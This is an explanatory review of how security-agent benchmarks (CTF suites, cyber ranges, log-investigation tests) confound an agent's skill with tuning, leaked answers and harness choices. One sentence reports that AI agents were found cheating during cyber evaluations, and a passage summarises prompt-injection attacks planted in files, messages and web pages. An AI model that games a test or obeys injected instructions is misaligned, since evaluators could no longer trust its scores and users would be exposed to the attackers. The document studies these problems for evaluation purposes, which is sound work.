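# Benchmarks that separate a security agent's capability from tuning to one environment

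## What goes into a security agent's score

A security agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out offensive or defensive security tasks. Offensive agents look for weaknesses in a program or network and exploit them, while defensive agents read the logs of an organisation's machines to decide whether an intruder is at work. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 papers about such systems, on topics ranging from penetration testing (attacking a system to test its defences) to malware analysis and incident response.

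Developers, buyers and governments judge security agents by benchmarks. A static benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that every agent receives unchanged. A single-environment benchmark is interactive, and every agent works in the same network, often a cyber range, which is an isolated network for practising or testing attack and defence. A high score on either kind may mean that the agent has skill that would carry over to other systems, or that someone has tuned it to that network, log format or set of published answers. Tuning here means fitting an agent's weights, prompts, tools, rules or stored knowledge to a particular environment or benchmark. Transfer is how much of its performance an agent keeps when the environment changes, or when the agent sees that environment differently. To tell skill from tuning, an evaluator has to change one component of the test at a time, and so has to know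 what the components are.

### A defender and an attacker at work

In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) had language-model agents defend a small emulated company network against a script that imitated the DarkSide ransomware group. In one run, a detection rule flagged a web server as suspicious, which triggered the agent. The agent queried the server's telemetry (its logs, alerts and network records) and found two streams of traffic to the same outside address. One came from the monitoring software. The other came from a process that contacted the address repeatedly, as malware does when it checks for orders from its operator. The agent judged the repeated contact malicious and named its address and port in a structured report. A program confirmed that the report had the required fields and that the requested action was permitted, and the system then blocked only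 that address and port. The attack did not spread beyond the machine where it began, and the attacker took no files.

If the agent had attributed the suspicious event to the address alone, blocking that address would also have cut off the monitoring. The agent had to identify the right process and port. Tying a detected event to the right process, host or account in the evidence is called grounding, and an agent can detect an attack but ground it incorrectly.

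Across 18 such runs, the agents stopped the attack 13 times. In the other five, the attacker reached seven machines and took four files. The immediate cause of four of those failures was that the model's last message lacked the report the checking program required. In one of the four, the model had produced eight reports earlier in the session. The score of 13 out of 18 therefore reflects both judgement about attacks and compliance with a format. The format is part of the harness, which is everything around the model: prompt, tools, memory, output parsing, retries and stopping rules.

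Other defensive agents stop at a verdict. The agent in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) starts from an alert that reads only "Suspicious behaviour". It receives a summary of the network log, chooses further database queries and text searches, and decides whether the alert is malicious, benign, uncertain or in need of another round. Because an agent can reach the right verdict for poor reasons, *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) scores the verdict separately from the evidence. It uses the term "alert parroting" for restating the alert without finding anything new. The paper's own agent recognised 97.1% of real incidents, but on those incidents it recovered only 41.9% of the findings that security engineers judged to require searching beyond the alert.

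Offensive security agents are usually tested on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which are deliberately vulnerable programs or systems that yield a secret string, the flag, when solved. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 of them from four competitions. One presents a login page with one-time passwords. The agent receives a short description and a copy of the site's source code with a dummy flag; the real flag is on a live server that the agent can reach only over the network. Using shell commands, the agent looks for weaknesses in the source and tries to exploit them on the server. A scoring program awards 1 for the correct flag and 0 for anything else. *Cybench* also divides each challenge into intermediate questions. In one run on the login challenge, an agent using GPT-4o got the flag but missed one of the four questions leading up to it, so it scored 1 on the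 outcome and 4/5 on the steps, with the flag counted as the fifth step.

They write the agent's loop as three operations:

$$r_t, a_t = \mathrm{Act}(m_t)$$
$$s_t, o_t = \mathrm{Execute}(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$
$$m_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}(m_t, r_t, o_t)$$

At step $t$, the agent uses its memory $m_t$ to write a response $r_t$ containing an action $a_t$, such as a shell command (Act). The action changes the environment's state from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$ and returns an observation $o_t$, such as the command's output (Execute). The agent then adds the response and the observation to its memory (Update). It repeats this loop until it submits an answer or exhausts its run budget, the limit on tokens, queries or steps in one attempt. The defender's loop is the same, with log queries in place of shell commands. Only Execute belongs to the environment, while Act and Update belong to the agent and contain design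 choices that have little to do with security. For instance, the *Cybench* agent keeps only its instructions and its last three exchanges in memory.

### The five parts of an evaluation

*ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for testing whether cyber defenders transfer. It describes every evaluation as a five-part tuple, $\langle A, E, O, \pi, P \rangle$, and the web-server run includes an example of each part.

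$A$ is the attack intent, the sequence of things an attacker does, described without addresses, ports, or details specific to any host or log format. Here, the attacker gets onto a machine, spreads to others, checks in with a controller, and copies files out.

$E$ is the environment in which the agent works. It consists of the web server and neighbouring machines, the services they run, the network layout, the addresses and the defences already in place.

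$O$ stands for the observations, which are what the agent is shown of the environment. Here they are the alert about the web server and the traffic records that the agent's queries returned. The telemetry schema is the field names and record structure in which telemetry is written. One product may record the offending process and its network connection in a single entry, while another keeps them in separate tables with a shared identifier.

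$\pi$ is the agent, model and harness together. It turns observations into actions.

$P$ is the policy, the rules that an action must respect. The web-server agent could request a network block and nothing else. *ARENA*'s prototype enforces a different rule, that a defender must collect evidence before it isolates a production machine. (In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by acting and receiving rewards, "policy" usually means $\pi$. Here it always means $P$.)

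Barbieri and colleagues conclude that a defender's competence is "a property of the whole tuple, not of $\pi$ alone". The 13 successes out of 18 were obtained with one attack, one small network, one telemetry store, three models with a fixed prompt for each task, and one permitted action. Changing any of these may change the result.

The tuple was written for defenders, but it fits a CTF challenge with one adjustment. The agent now carries out the attack instead of facing it, so $A$ becomes the kind of weakness it must find and use. $E$ is the set of containers, $O$ is the source files and command output, and $P$ is the rules of the exercise, such as which server the agent may touch.

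### Why environment and observations are hard to separate

Observations come from the environment, so nearly any change to $E$ also changes $O$. If the same intrusion is staged in a Windows network instead of a Linux one, the processes, accounts and event types in the records all differ. *ARENA* defines $E$ to include the telemetry stack, the software that collects and stores the logs. This is sensible because, in the web-server run, the monitoring software's own traffic appeared among the records the agent had to interpret, at the same address as the malware's traffic. Swapping one log collector for another in a live network therefore changes what happens there as well as how the records look.

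Some notation makes the distinction exact. Let the state $s_t$ be everything true of the network at step $t$, including which machines the attacker holds. A transition rule $T$ gives the next state, and an observation function $\phi$ gives what the agent sees:

$$s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_t \sim \phi(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) models network defence in this form. The hidden state includes the network's layout, each host's condition, the attacker's progress and any changes the defender has made. $T$ covers both the attacker's and the defender's moves, and the defender sees only noisy evidence from detectors. To compare variants of a task, *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds a context, a setting that stays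 fixed during an attempt but may differ between attempts. The context can alter the starting state, $T$, $\phi$ or the reward.

Changing $O$ alone means replacing $\phi$ while keeping the starting state and $T$ fixed. In practice, this means writing one list of events in several formats, as *ARENA* does with a single attack in three schemas. If a new format only renames fields, or splits a record into rows that an identifier still links, it keeps all the evidence, so a lower score suggests a problem with how the agent reads that evidence. If the format drops fields, a lower score may only mean that the remaining evidence is too little for any agent to find the answer.

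Changing $E$ with the schema fixed means keeping the logging rules but altering $T$ or the starting state. If the same log collector runs in a second network, the field names stay the same, but the hostnames, the volume of background traffic and the attacker's route change. An evaluator can therefore hold the schema constant but not the observations.

In a live test, if an unfamiliar format leads the agent to take a different action, the network goes through a different sequence of states, even though $T$ is unchanged. Everything the agent sees afterwards then differs in content as well as format. Replaying recorded events avoids this, but the agent's actions then have no effect.

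The case for separating a security agent's capability from its tuning to one environment comes partly from video games. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found that an agent trained on *Sonic the Hedgehog* was attending to the timer and scoreboard, which change as the agent progresses through a level. An agent that could see only the scoreboard still reached the target reward in training. When they blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one neural network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. They then built tests in which the state and its transitions stay fixed and only the irrelevant part of the observation varies.

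Logs can also contain details that give away the answer. In the PocketAgents trials, the attacker's controller used a fixed endpoint, so a defender that had learned the port number could have blocked it without recognising the attacker's behaviour. Barbieri and colleagues report no sign of this, and in the trace of the web-server run the agent worked from the process and its traffic. However, repeating one scenario cannot rule out the shortcut.

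### Where tuning can sit

At least six components of a security agent can be tuned to one environment. Most of them are in the harness, though people tend to look for tuning in the model's weights. The survey by Nie and colleagues describes many of these components.

- Weights. A developer can train the model further on solved tasks, or train a controller from scratch for one network. Doppalapudi and colleagues did the latter for their reinforcement-learning baseline, with fresh training for networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 hosts, while the language models they compared with it kept the same weights throughout.
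- The prompt. Eilertsen and colleagues tell their model to watch for repeated login failures, scanning and signs of uploaded malicious files. Their test log contains reconnaissance, password guessing and a break-in on a web server. The hints are sound advice for any web server, and they also match the test.
- Tools and parsers. The same system offers the model ready-made queries for the logs of Suricata, a network intrusion detector. Someone would have to rewrite them for a product with other field names.
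- Retrieved playbooks, meaning documents that the agent looks up during a run. They may hold general procedures, or they may hold one organisation's procedures or an old challenge's solution.
- Memory that lasts from one run to the next, such as a store of earlier findings or a map of known machines. It helps on a second visit to the same network and may mislead in a different one.
- Hand-made features. The defender in Doppalapudi and colleagues' simulation never reads a raw log. For each host it receives the current alert, a fading history of past alerts and an estimate, from 0 to 6, of how far the attack has gone. Whoever designed those features did part of the detecting.

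None of this is cheating in itself, because a defender needs local facts. Traffic that resembles malware contacting its control server may come from an update service, and a bulk transfer may be the nightly backup. Barbieri and colleagues therefore put trusted subnets, host roles and permitted services in a context file separate from the prompt, where an evaluator can inspect and replace them. The separation is not quite complete. For the agent that looks for stolen data, the context file lists monitoring ports as permitted, but the prompt also contains an instruction to leave some monitoring ports out of the first query. Replacing only the file would therefore leave a detail of the old network in the prompt.

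A prompt can also suit a particular model rather than a particular network. In the PocketAgents runs, GPT-5.2 stopped the attack six times out of six and GPT-4o-mini two times out of six. But every model used the same prompts, and Barbieri and colleagues warn that a model that failed with those prompts might have passed with different ones.

### Three meanings of "capability"

Two evaluators can test the same agent, disagree about its capability and both be right, because "capability" can refer to three different quantities. Let $R_e(b)$ be the agent's score in environment $e$ after someone has spent effort $b$ adjusting it to that environment, where effort is measured in engineer-hours, computing time or practice runs. Capability can mean $R_e(0)$, the agent's score in a new environment without adjustment, the best score it can reach with adjustment, or the effort $b$ needed to reach a required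 score.

Performance without adjustment is what Kirk and colleagues study under the name zero-shot policy transfer. The developer may train on one set of contexts, the test uses another, and no training or data from the test contexts is allowed. The agent may still adapt within an attempt, so one that begins by looking up the field names in an unfamiliar log is not breaking the rule. They define the generalisation gap as

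$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}}),$$

the average score on the training contexts minus the average on the test contexts. A small gap can mislead. An agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero, and test contexts that happen to be easier will hide a real loss. They advise reporting test performance first and the gap beside it. With language models there is a further difficulty, since outsiders seldom know everything the model saw in training. The environment in which the developers tuned the agent usually has to stand in for $C_{\text{train}}$.

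Elicitation is the search for the best performance after adjustment. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes it as unlocking or enhancing a model's latent abilities after training, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or a better harness. It cites research that estimates the gains as equivalent to five to twenty times more training compute. Guidelines from the evaluation organisation METR (2024) tell evaluators to use the best-performing version they have, and to separate "spurious" bottlenecks, which are easy to fix, from "real" ones with no obvious fix. The missing reports in the PocketAgents runs look like a spurious bottleneck. How far evaluators should take elicitation is unsettled. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target at the enhancement a motivated bad actor would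 carry out, but acknowledges that some further improvement is always possible. Because there is always room for improvement, a "best" score means little without the budget that produced it.

The compute budget for adapting an agent can be small. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an attacker the equivalent of eight hours on one H100-class graphics processor, with no outside help or stronger model. Success on held-out challenges from InterCode CTF, a set drawn from a high-school competition, rose by more than 40% relative to the starting agent. They distinguish adaptation-time compute, which improves the agent before use, from deployment-time compute, which is used for longer or repeated attempts on the target. Repeated attempts need a target that resets, unlike a login page that locks the account after several failures,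 so the compute needed to reach a given score depends on $E$ as well as on the agent.

Different users of an evaluation need different measurements. The US standards agency NIST (2026) counts business decision-makers, procurement specialists and researchers among the users of AI evaluation reports. A buyer needs to know the agent's unadjusted score in a network like the buyer's own, and how much effort it would take to raise it. The vendor's best score in its own range provides neither. A risk assessor studying what an attacker could do with a model needs the best score that attacker has the means to reach. A low unadjusted score should not reassure the assessor if a few hours of computing would raise it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's AI Code of Practice requires elicitation to match both the capabilities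 of potential misusers and the model's expected use. A researcher who claims that a method generalises needs the unadjusted score across several environments, with a full account of any earlier tuning.

Suppose one agent solves 50% of the tasks in a new network without tuning and slightly more after engineers tune it for a month, while another improves from 30% to 80% in the same time. A small firm with no engineers available for tuning should buy the first. If the tasks are attacks, a risk assessor should worry more about the second, because it solves more of them once tuned.

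## What a static or single-environment benchmark can show

A published score for a security agent usually comes from one set of tasks and one harness. To interpret the score, an evaluator has to know which parts of the test stayed the same across tasks, because a developer can tune an agent to those parts. For example, if every attack begins on the same machine, the agent can look there first.

### What current benchmarks vary

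Question sets give the model no environment to act in. *SECURE* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024) asks language models questions about industrial control systems, the computers that run industrial equipment. In 2,036 of the questions, the model picks one of four answers from memory. In another 466, it reads the description of a newly published vulnerability and judges whether a statement about it is true. The topics vary, but in every case the model reads a short text and gives an answer.

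CTF suites such as *Cybench*, InterCode CTF and NYU CTF Bench add a small environment, typically a few containers for each challenge. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a comparable suite of 96 self-contained tasks, which the strongest models have nearly saturated. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt. Such suites also don't test whether a model can join steps together. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models that do well on single tasks often fail when they have to sequence them.

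Other offensive benchmarks use real software instead of puzzles. CyberGym has agents reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) points out that this fixed set will age as vendors patch the software and models train on the data. ExploitBench goes further by requiring working exploits, but all 41 of its vulnerabilities are in one program, the V8 engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. AISI and its US counterpart CAISI used ExploitBench in a joint assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

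ExCyTIn-Bench tests defensive agents by having them investigate threats from alerts and security logs. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) has them hunt for attackers by running database queries over raw Windows logs. The attack changes and a simulator shifts the timestamps, but the type of log stays the same. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also vary the machine in *SecRespond*. They broke into ten cloud hosts and gave each agent a frozen copy of the disk, with the alerts and scan results from a security product. The agent writes reports and a repair plan, which language models grade against 280 checkpoints.

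AISI's "The Last Ones" is a single range that simulates a corporate network of about 20 hosts. The agent has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network, the route and the target are identical in every run. *AgentCyberRange*, by Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), has eight ranges and a separate set of web applications. *DefenderBench*, by Zhang, Côté and colleagues (2025), is a broader collection of question sets and hands-on tasks, and so is *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, by Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025).

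| Benchmark | Size | Recent result | What changes between tasks | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets, such as *SECURE* | 2,036 multiple-choice questions and four other sets | Sanz-Gómez and colleagues: about 70% on similar sets (2025) | Topic | Text in, answer out |
| CTF-style suites | *Cybench* 40, AISI's suite 96 | AISI: six longest tasks solved on every attempt (May 2026) | Weakness, files, containers | Small self-contained target |
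| ExploitBench | 41 vulnerabilities | UK AISI / CAISI: strongest models gained full control in 20 of 41 on average (July 2026) | Vulnerability | Target program |
| *Cyber Defense Benchmark* | 106 attack procedures | Chona and colleagues: best model flagged 3.8% of malicious events (April 2026) | Attack, timestamps | Windows logs, query interface |
| *SecRespond* | 10 hosts, 280 checkpoints | Wang and colleagues: best of 23 models scored 72.4% (2026) | Operating system, entry point, attack | Harness, kind of evidence, form of report |
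| The Last Ones | 32 steps, about 20 hosts | UK AISI / CAISI: strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps; best solve rates 6 and 7 in 10 (July 2026) | Nothing | Network, route, target |
| *AgentCyberRange* | 8 ranges with 156 hosts; 110 web vulnerabilities | Liu and colleagues: best system completed 31.7% of range tasks and 16.1% of web tasks (2026) | Network, services, defences, route | Prompt template, step budget |
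| *DefenderBench* | 8 datasets | Zhang, Côté and colleagues: best average 81.65 (2025) | Task, data, metric | Simple harness |
| *CAIBench* | Over 10,000 items | Sanz-Gómez and colleagues: 20–40% in live attack-and-defence contests (2025) | Task, target, difficulty | Very little |

### Why different agents can earn the same score

Suppose a benchmark consists of 100 intrusions in one company network, and an agent passes a case if it names the malicious process. Two hypothetical agents, Tracer and Portwatch, each pass 80.

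Tracer follows every suspicious connection back to the process that opened it and checks what else that process did. This works in 80 of the 100 intrusions. A developer who had studied the network instructed Portwatch to blame whatever process is using port 8443. The attacker's controller uses that port in 75 of the intrusions, and Portwatch passes all 75. It has to investigate the other 25, which it does badly, and it passes five of them.

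On a second, equally hard network where the controller never uses port 8443, Tracer still passes 80. Portwatch has to investigate, which it does successfully one time in five, so it passes 20. The original scores gave no indication of this 60-point difference.

In statistics, data identify a quantity if enough of them would determine its value. Scores from one network do not identify transfer. An evaluator could run the same 100 intrusions a thousand times and learn only that both agents score 80. Bayes' rule expresses the problem. Let $T$ be the hypothesis that an agent's skill transfers and $F$ the hypothesis that someone fitted it to the test:

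$$\frac{P(T \mid 80)}{P(F \mid 80)} = \frac{P(80 \mid T)}{P(80 \mid F)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(F)}$$

If both kinds of agent are equally likely to score 80, the first fraction on the right is 1, so the score does not change the evaluator's odds.

Results from *AgentCyberRange* suggest how much prior knowledge of the test environment could raise an agent's score. At the lowest information level, the agent receives only the address of an entry point. Higher levels add the network layout, then specific vulnerabilities and other hints. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, completed 31.7% of the range tasks unaided and 46.3% with more concrete hints. A developer who had seen the ranges could put the same information into the agent's prompt or memory beforehand, and the agent might then score about 46% on the supposedly unaided test with no change in the model.

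Some benchmark designers nevertheless infer general ability from one network. Cai, DeStefano and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities*, propose five incident-response tasks in a network modelled on that of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company that suffered a ransomware attack. They argue that a system that does remarkably well on these tasks should do the same in real operations, because the dependencies between the tasks are representative. That is a reason to expect the system to coordinate such tasks well elsewhere, but it doesn't rule out that the system was fitted to this network's layout or logs. They also want evaluators to score only outcomes and ignore the agent's procedure, which would mean ignoring the trace where a trick like Portwatch's might show up.

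### How far other evidence can help

In *ARENA*, Barbieri and colleagues claim that neither a static benchmark nor a single range can distinguish an agent's capability from an artefact of the environment in which it was tuned. This is correct if the evaluator knows only the score, but evaluators usually know more. If they know that the tasks are varied, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule changes, because an agent tuned to the environment is less likely to score highly on varied tasks. Facts about how the developers built and trained the agent change the prior odds that it was tuned this way.

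The value of variety can be calculated. Suppose a shortcut works in at most a fraction $s$ of the tasks, and the agent passes a fraction $Y$. Even if the agent used the shortcut wherever it worked, it must have passed at least $Y - s$ of the tasks without it. Its success rate $k$ on the tasks where the shortcut fails therefore satisfies

$$k \ge \frac{Y - s}{1 - s}.$$

For port 8443, $s$ is 0.75 and $Y$ is 0.80, so the score guarantees only a 20% success rate without the trick. If the designers had varied the ports so that the trick worked in at most 30% of the intrusions, the same score would guarantee 71%.

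This method fails for anything that all the tasks share. A parser written for one log format helps in every task, so $s$ is 1 and no tasks remain on which to measure the agent without it. The 106 attack procedures in the *Cyber Defense Benchmark* are a good safeguard against an agent that has memorized a few attacks, but they don't protect against one fitted to Windows logs. Barbieri and colleagues' claim holds in full for that kind of tuning.

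Secret test sets keep a model from seeing the answers in training, but its developers may still have trained it on the test's format. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that a model trained on the general structure of CTF challenges or multiple-choice security questions may score higher on unseen ones, regardless of its true ability, but they do not measure this effect. Secrecy also does not stop an agent from cheating during the test. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found such cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

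Better evidence comes from an agent with no prior exposure to the setting. Bhusal and colleagues approximated this by writing some questions about vulnerabilities published after the models' training data ended. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a similar example involving harnesses. It compares 13 specialised penetration-testing agents with two general coding agents given only minimal prompts. The coding agents scored 72 and 69, above most of the specialised ones. The coding agents' harnesses were not designed for penetration testing, so harness tuning is a poor explanation for those scores.

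A single range is a small transfer test if both the model and the harness are new to it, because it then measures the unadjusted score, $R_e(0)$, in a new environment. The Last Ones comes close to meeting this condition. The range is not open source, and AISI's original evaluation used a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). In AISI's tests, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview solved the range in 6 of 10 attempts. Fitting to that particular network is unlikely to explain this result, although the developers may have trained the model on other simulated networks with a planted route for the attacker.

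The result is much weaker evidence about other networks. Six successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 31% to 83%, and that interval applies only to further runs in the same cyber range. In AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", the same model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Two ranges that differ in difficulty as well as layout are too few to show how much the success rate would vary across twenty. A single-environment score can therefore be good evidence of some transferable skill, if the evaluator has reliable facts about how the agent was made, but it cannot show how much of that score the agent would keep in another environment.

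### Why a low score is ambiguous too

A low score can come from a lack of security skill, too little time or information, or a harness that hinders the model. On The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that the record of steps cannot show whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or was unable to sustain a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so its results probably understate their capability slightly.

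Results also depend on the run budget. AISI limits each task in its suite to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this limit and its simple harness lower success rates. In the ranges, it allows up to 100 million tokens and expects performance to keep improving beyond that.

Results from the *Cyber Defense Benchmark* show how much a low score can depend on what the agent is told. In the original test, Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of five models and flagged only 3.8% of malicious events. In a later release from Simbian, the company behind the benchmark, the same model averaged 46%, according to MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models*. Agents had no guidance in the original test but received a threat briefing in the later one, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*. The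 two releases may count success differently, so the whole rise cannot be attributed to the briefing. All the models still failed the later test, which required more than 50% recall on every category of attacker behaviour. But someone who saw only the 3.8% might have concluded that the model could barely hunt for attackers.

Graded hints can narrow down the cause of a failure. In the web tasks of *AgentCyberRange*, the agent first receives only an application's address, then also learns which pages are vulnerable, and then what type of vulnerability each one has. The best system's success rate rose from 16.1% to 33.0% with more concrete hints. Missing information was therefore the obstacle in about a sixth of the tasks, while the two-thirds that remained unsolved must have involved some difficulty besides finding the right page.

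Tuning an agent to one environment can also lower its score in another. Peng and colleagues removed the stored knowledge from six penetration-testing agents, and three of them improved markedly, one from 42 to 57. The stored knowledge had hurt those three mainly because the notes they retrieved did not match the target and led them to pursue the wrong weaknesses. A capable agent may therefore score low in a new network because it is following instructions meant for the old one.

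### Why collections of environments do not settle it

Comparing an agent's results across many environments can separate capability from tuning only if the environments differ in one respect at a time, and those in current collections differ in several.

In *SecRespond*, a lower score on the two Windows hosts than on the eight Linux ones would not by itself show that an agent's skill fails to transfer to Windows, because the attacks also differ. Each Linux attack involves 8 to 11 techniques from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, while the Windows attacks involve only 3 or 4. Every Linux attack includes hijacking the machine's computing power, and neither Windows attack does. Four of the hosts run the same version of Ubuntu, so an evaluator can compare attacks with the operating system held fixed. But a test of transfer needs the same attack on different operating systems,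 and no attack in the benchmark appears on more than one.

The benchmark has a different purpose, so this is not a mistake. Wang and colleagues chose the hosts to resemble the mix of incidents on 372 real compromised cloud machines. The average across those hosts is a rough estimate of how well an agent would handle that mix.

The tests in *CAIBench* differ in even more ways. Models scored about 70% on knowledge questions and 22% on challenges involving robots. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues conclude that knowing about security does not imply being able to attack and defend. The scores support that conclusion, but they do not show that robots are an especially hard environment for these models, because one test was multiple-choice and the other hands-on, and the target and difficulty also differed. Guessing also earns some marks on a multiple-choice question and almost none when the answer is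 a secret string. *CTI-REALM*, by Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, tests agents that write detection rules for Linux, cloud platforms and Kubernetes clusters. The attacks also vary in complexity, so a difference in scores between platforms would need the same caution.

Averaging hides further differences. The *DefenderBench* score is the unweighted mean of results on tasks as different as spotting phishing messages, repairing code and taking over a simulated network. Two of its eight datasets are simulated networks with fixed layouts. If a developer tuned an agent to those two and raised its share of captured machines from 50% to 100% in both, its overall score would rise by 12.5 points, more than the 9.8-point gap between the best model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the best open-weight one.

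Uniformly high scores across several dissimilar environments are better evidence of general skill than one high score, because a developer relying on tuning would have to tune the agent to each environment separately. But current agents rarely score uniformly high, and when scores are uneven, an evaluator cannot tell from the collection of environments which change between them caused the difference.

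### When only the deployed combination matters

Some evaluators would say that separating capability from tuning is misplaced effort, because an organisation deploys a particular model in a particular harness and network. If that combination stops attacks, it hardly matters to them how much of the success comes from tuning.

In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) similarly treat safety as a joint property of the model and the harness. They gave agents ordinary tasks in which a file, message or web page contained a malicious instruction. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded in 54.7% of runs in the OpenClaw harness and 12.6% in the Nanobot harness. MiniMax M3 resisted attacks better than GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw but worse in Nanobot. A safety score for the model alone would have misled users of at least one of these harnesses.

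The argument holds for a company deciding whether to switch on an agent in its current network, because the company needs that agent's success rate there, local knowledge included. It also holds for a team checking whether an update has made its agent worse. But the company doesn't control the attacker. Portwatch would protect it only until an attacker chose a different port. A test of a deployed defender can therefore hold the network and the harness fixed, but it must still vary the attack.

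The argument does not justify applying a score to a different combination. If the company replaces its logging product or takes over another firm's network, the combination changes and the old score no longer applies. Buyers who rely on results from a vendor's own range are already applying a score to a different combination, as are researchers who claim that a method works in general.

Risk assessors often cannot test the combination of model, harness and target that matters, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can build harnesses and choose targets that no evaluator has seen. The test ranges are also easier than many of those targets. The Last Ones, for example, has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. When the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved it in one of ten attempts, UK AISI / CAISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly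 defended company systems if given initial access and told to do so. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that assessments now probably need active defenders because simpler settings are no longer hard enough for agents. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

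## Ruling out remembered answers with new and rewritten challenges

The simplest explanation of a high score is that the agent had access to the answer. The flag or a walkthrough may have been in the model's training data, the agent may have found it online during the test, or the evaluators may have left it in the test environment by mistake. In each case, the agent can submit a correct flag without any security skill, so an evaluator should rule these out before looking for subtler kinds of tuning.

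Each kind of leak needs its own check. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts leaks by the countermeasure that fails to stop them. For instance, keeping the test set secret does not help if the model trained on the public documents the questions are based on. Designers also cannot guarantee when they release a benchmark that an agent won't look up the answer later, so the evaluator has to check every run for this.

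### Old challenges and live competitions

One way to rule out remembered answers is to test agents on challenges that nobody has published yet. Hundreds of CTF competitions take place every year, and *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) entered agents in five of them in July and August 2025. All the agents shared one team account. A program between the agents and the competition server kept a separate record for each agent and passed on only the first correct flag for each challenge. Every agent could therefore attempt every challenge from scratch, while the public scoreboard gained only one team.

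They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in two harnesses, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. Each agent had three attempts per challenge and could spend about $3 on each attempt. The same six agents also tried 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, which reuses material from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the live ones. Each agent's solve rate was at least twice as high on the old challenges.

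The absolute scores are out of date. According to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), recent agents have solve rates that would put them in the upper half of a live leaderboard. The gap between old and live challenges is of more lasting interest, but it has two possible causes. Let $q_{\text{old}}$ and $q_{\text{live}}$ be the percentages of challenges that the agents would solve without remembering any answers, and let $c$ be the percentage of old challenges that they solve only because they remember the answer. Then

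$$14.4 - 6.3 = (q_{\text{old}} - q_{\text{live}}) + c.$$

If the two sets are equally hard, the bracketed term is zero and $c$ is 8.1, so memory accounts for more than half of the score on the old challenges. If the old challenges are easier, $c$ is smaller and may be zero. The two scores alone are not enough to tell which is true.

To compare difficulty, Lee and colleagues used the weights that the website CTFtime assigns to competitions, based on participation, teams' placings and community votes. The old competitions have a mean weight of 31.64 and the live ones 39.64. By this measure the live events were somewhat harder, so difficulty may explain part of the gap. But a weight describes a whole event, so it doesn't control for the difficulty of individual challenges or for how well they suit a language model working through a command line. All six agents solved something in UIUCTF, which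 had the highest weight of the five (69.35), while two of them earned no rank in CubeCTF, which had a weight of 24.71. CubeCTF had about half as many challenges, which may be part of the reason, but the weights are still a rough guide to what agents find hard.

Lee and colleagues also tried to suppress memory by telling D-CIPHER to use no prior knowledge of the challenge and to rely on its own reasoning. Across two of the models, its success rate on the old challenges fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, and they infer that a significant part of the original score probably came from contamination. This is weak evidence, because a model may ignore the instruction, or it may stop using general security knowledge along with anything it remembers about the challenge. Angulo and colleagues do not count such instructions as a control, because the integrity of the test would then depend on whether the system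 being tested follows them.

The ranking of models was more consistent. Averaged over the two harnesses, GPT-4.1 came first, Gemini second and Claude third on both sets. However, each agent solved only 9 to 17 live challenges. With D-CIPHER, Gemini solved one more live challenge than each of the other models, which is too small a difference to rank them.

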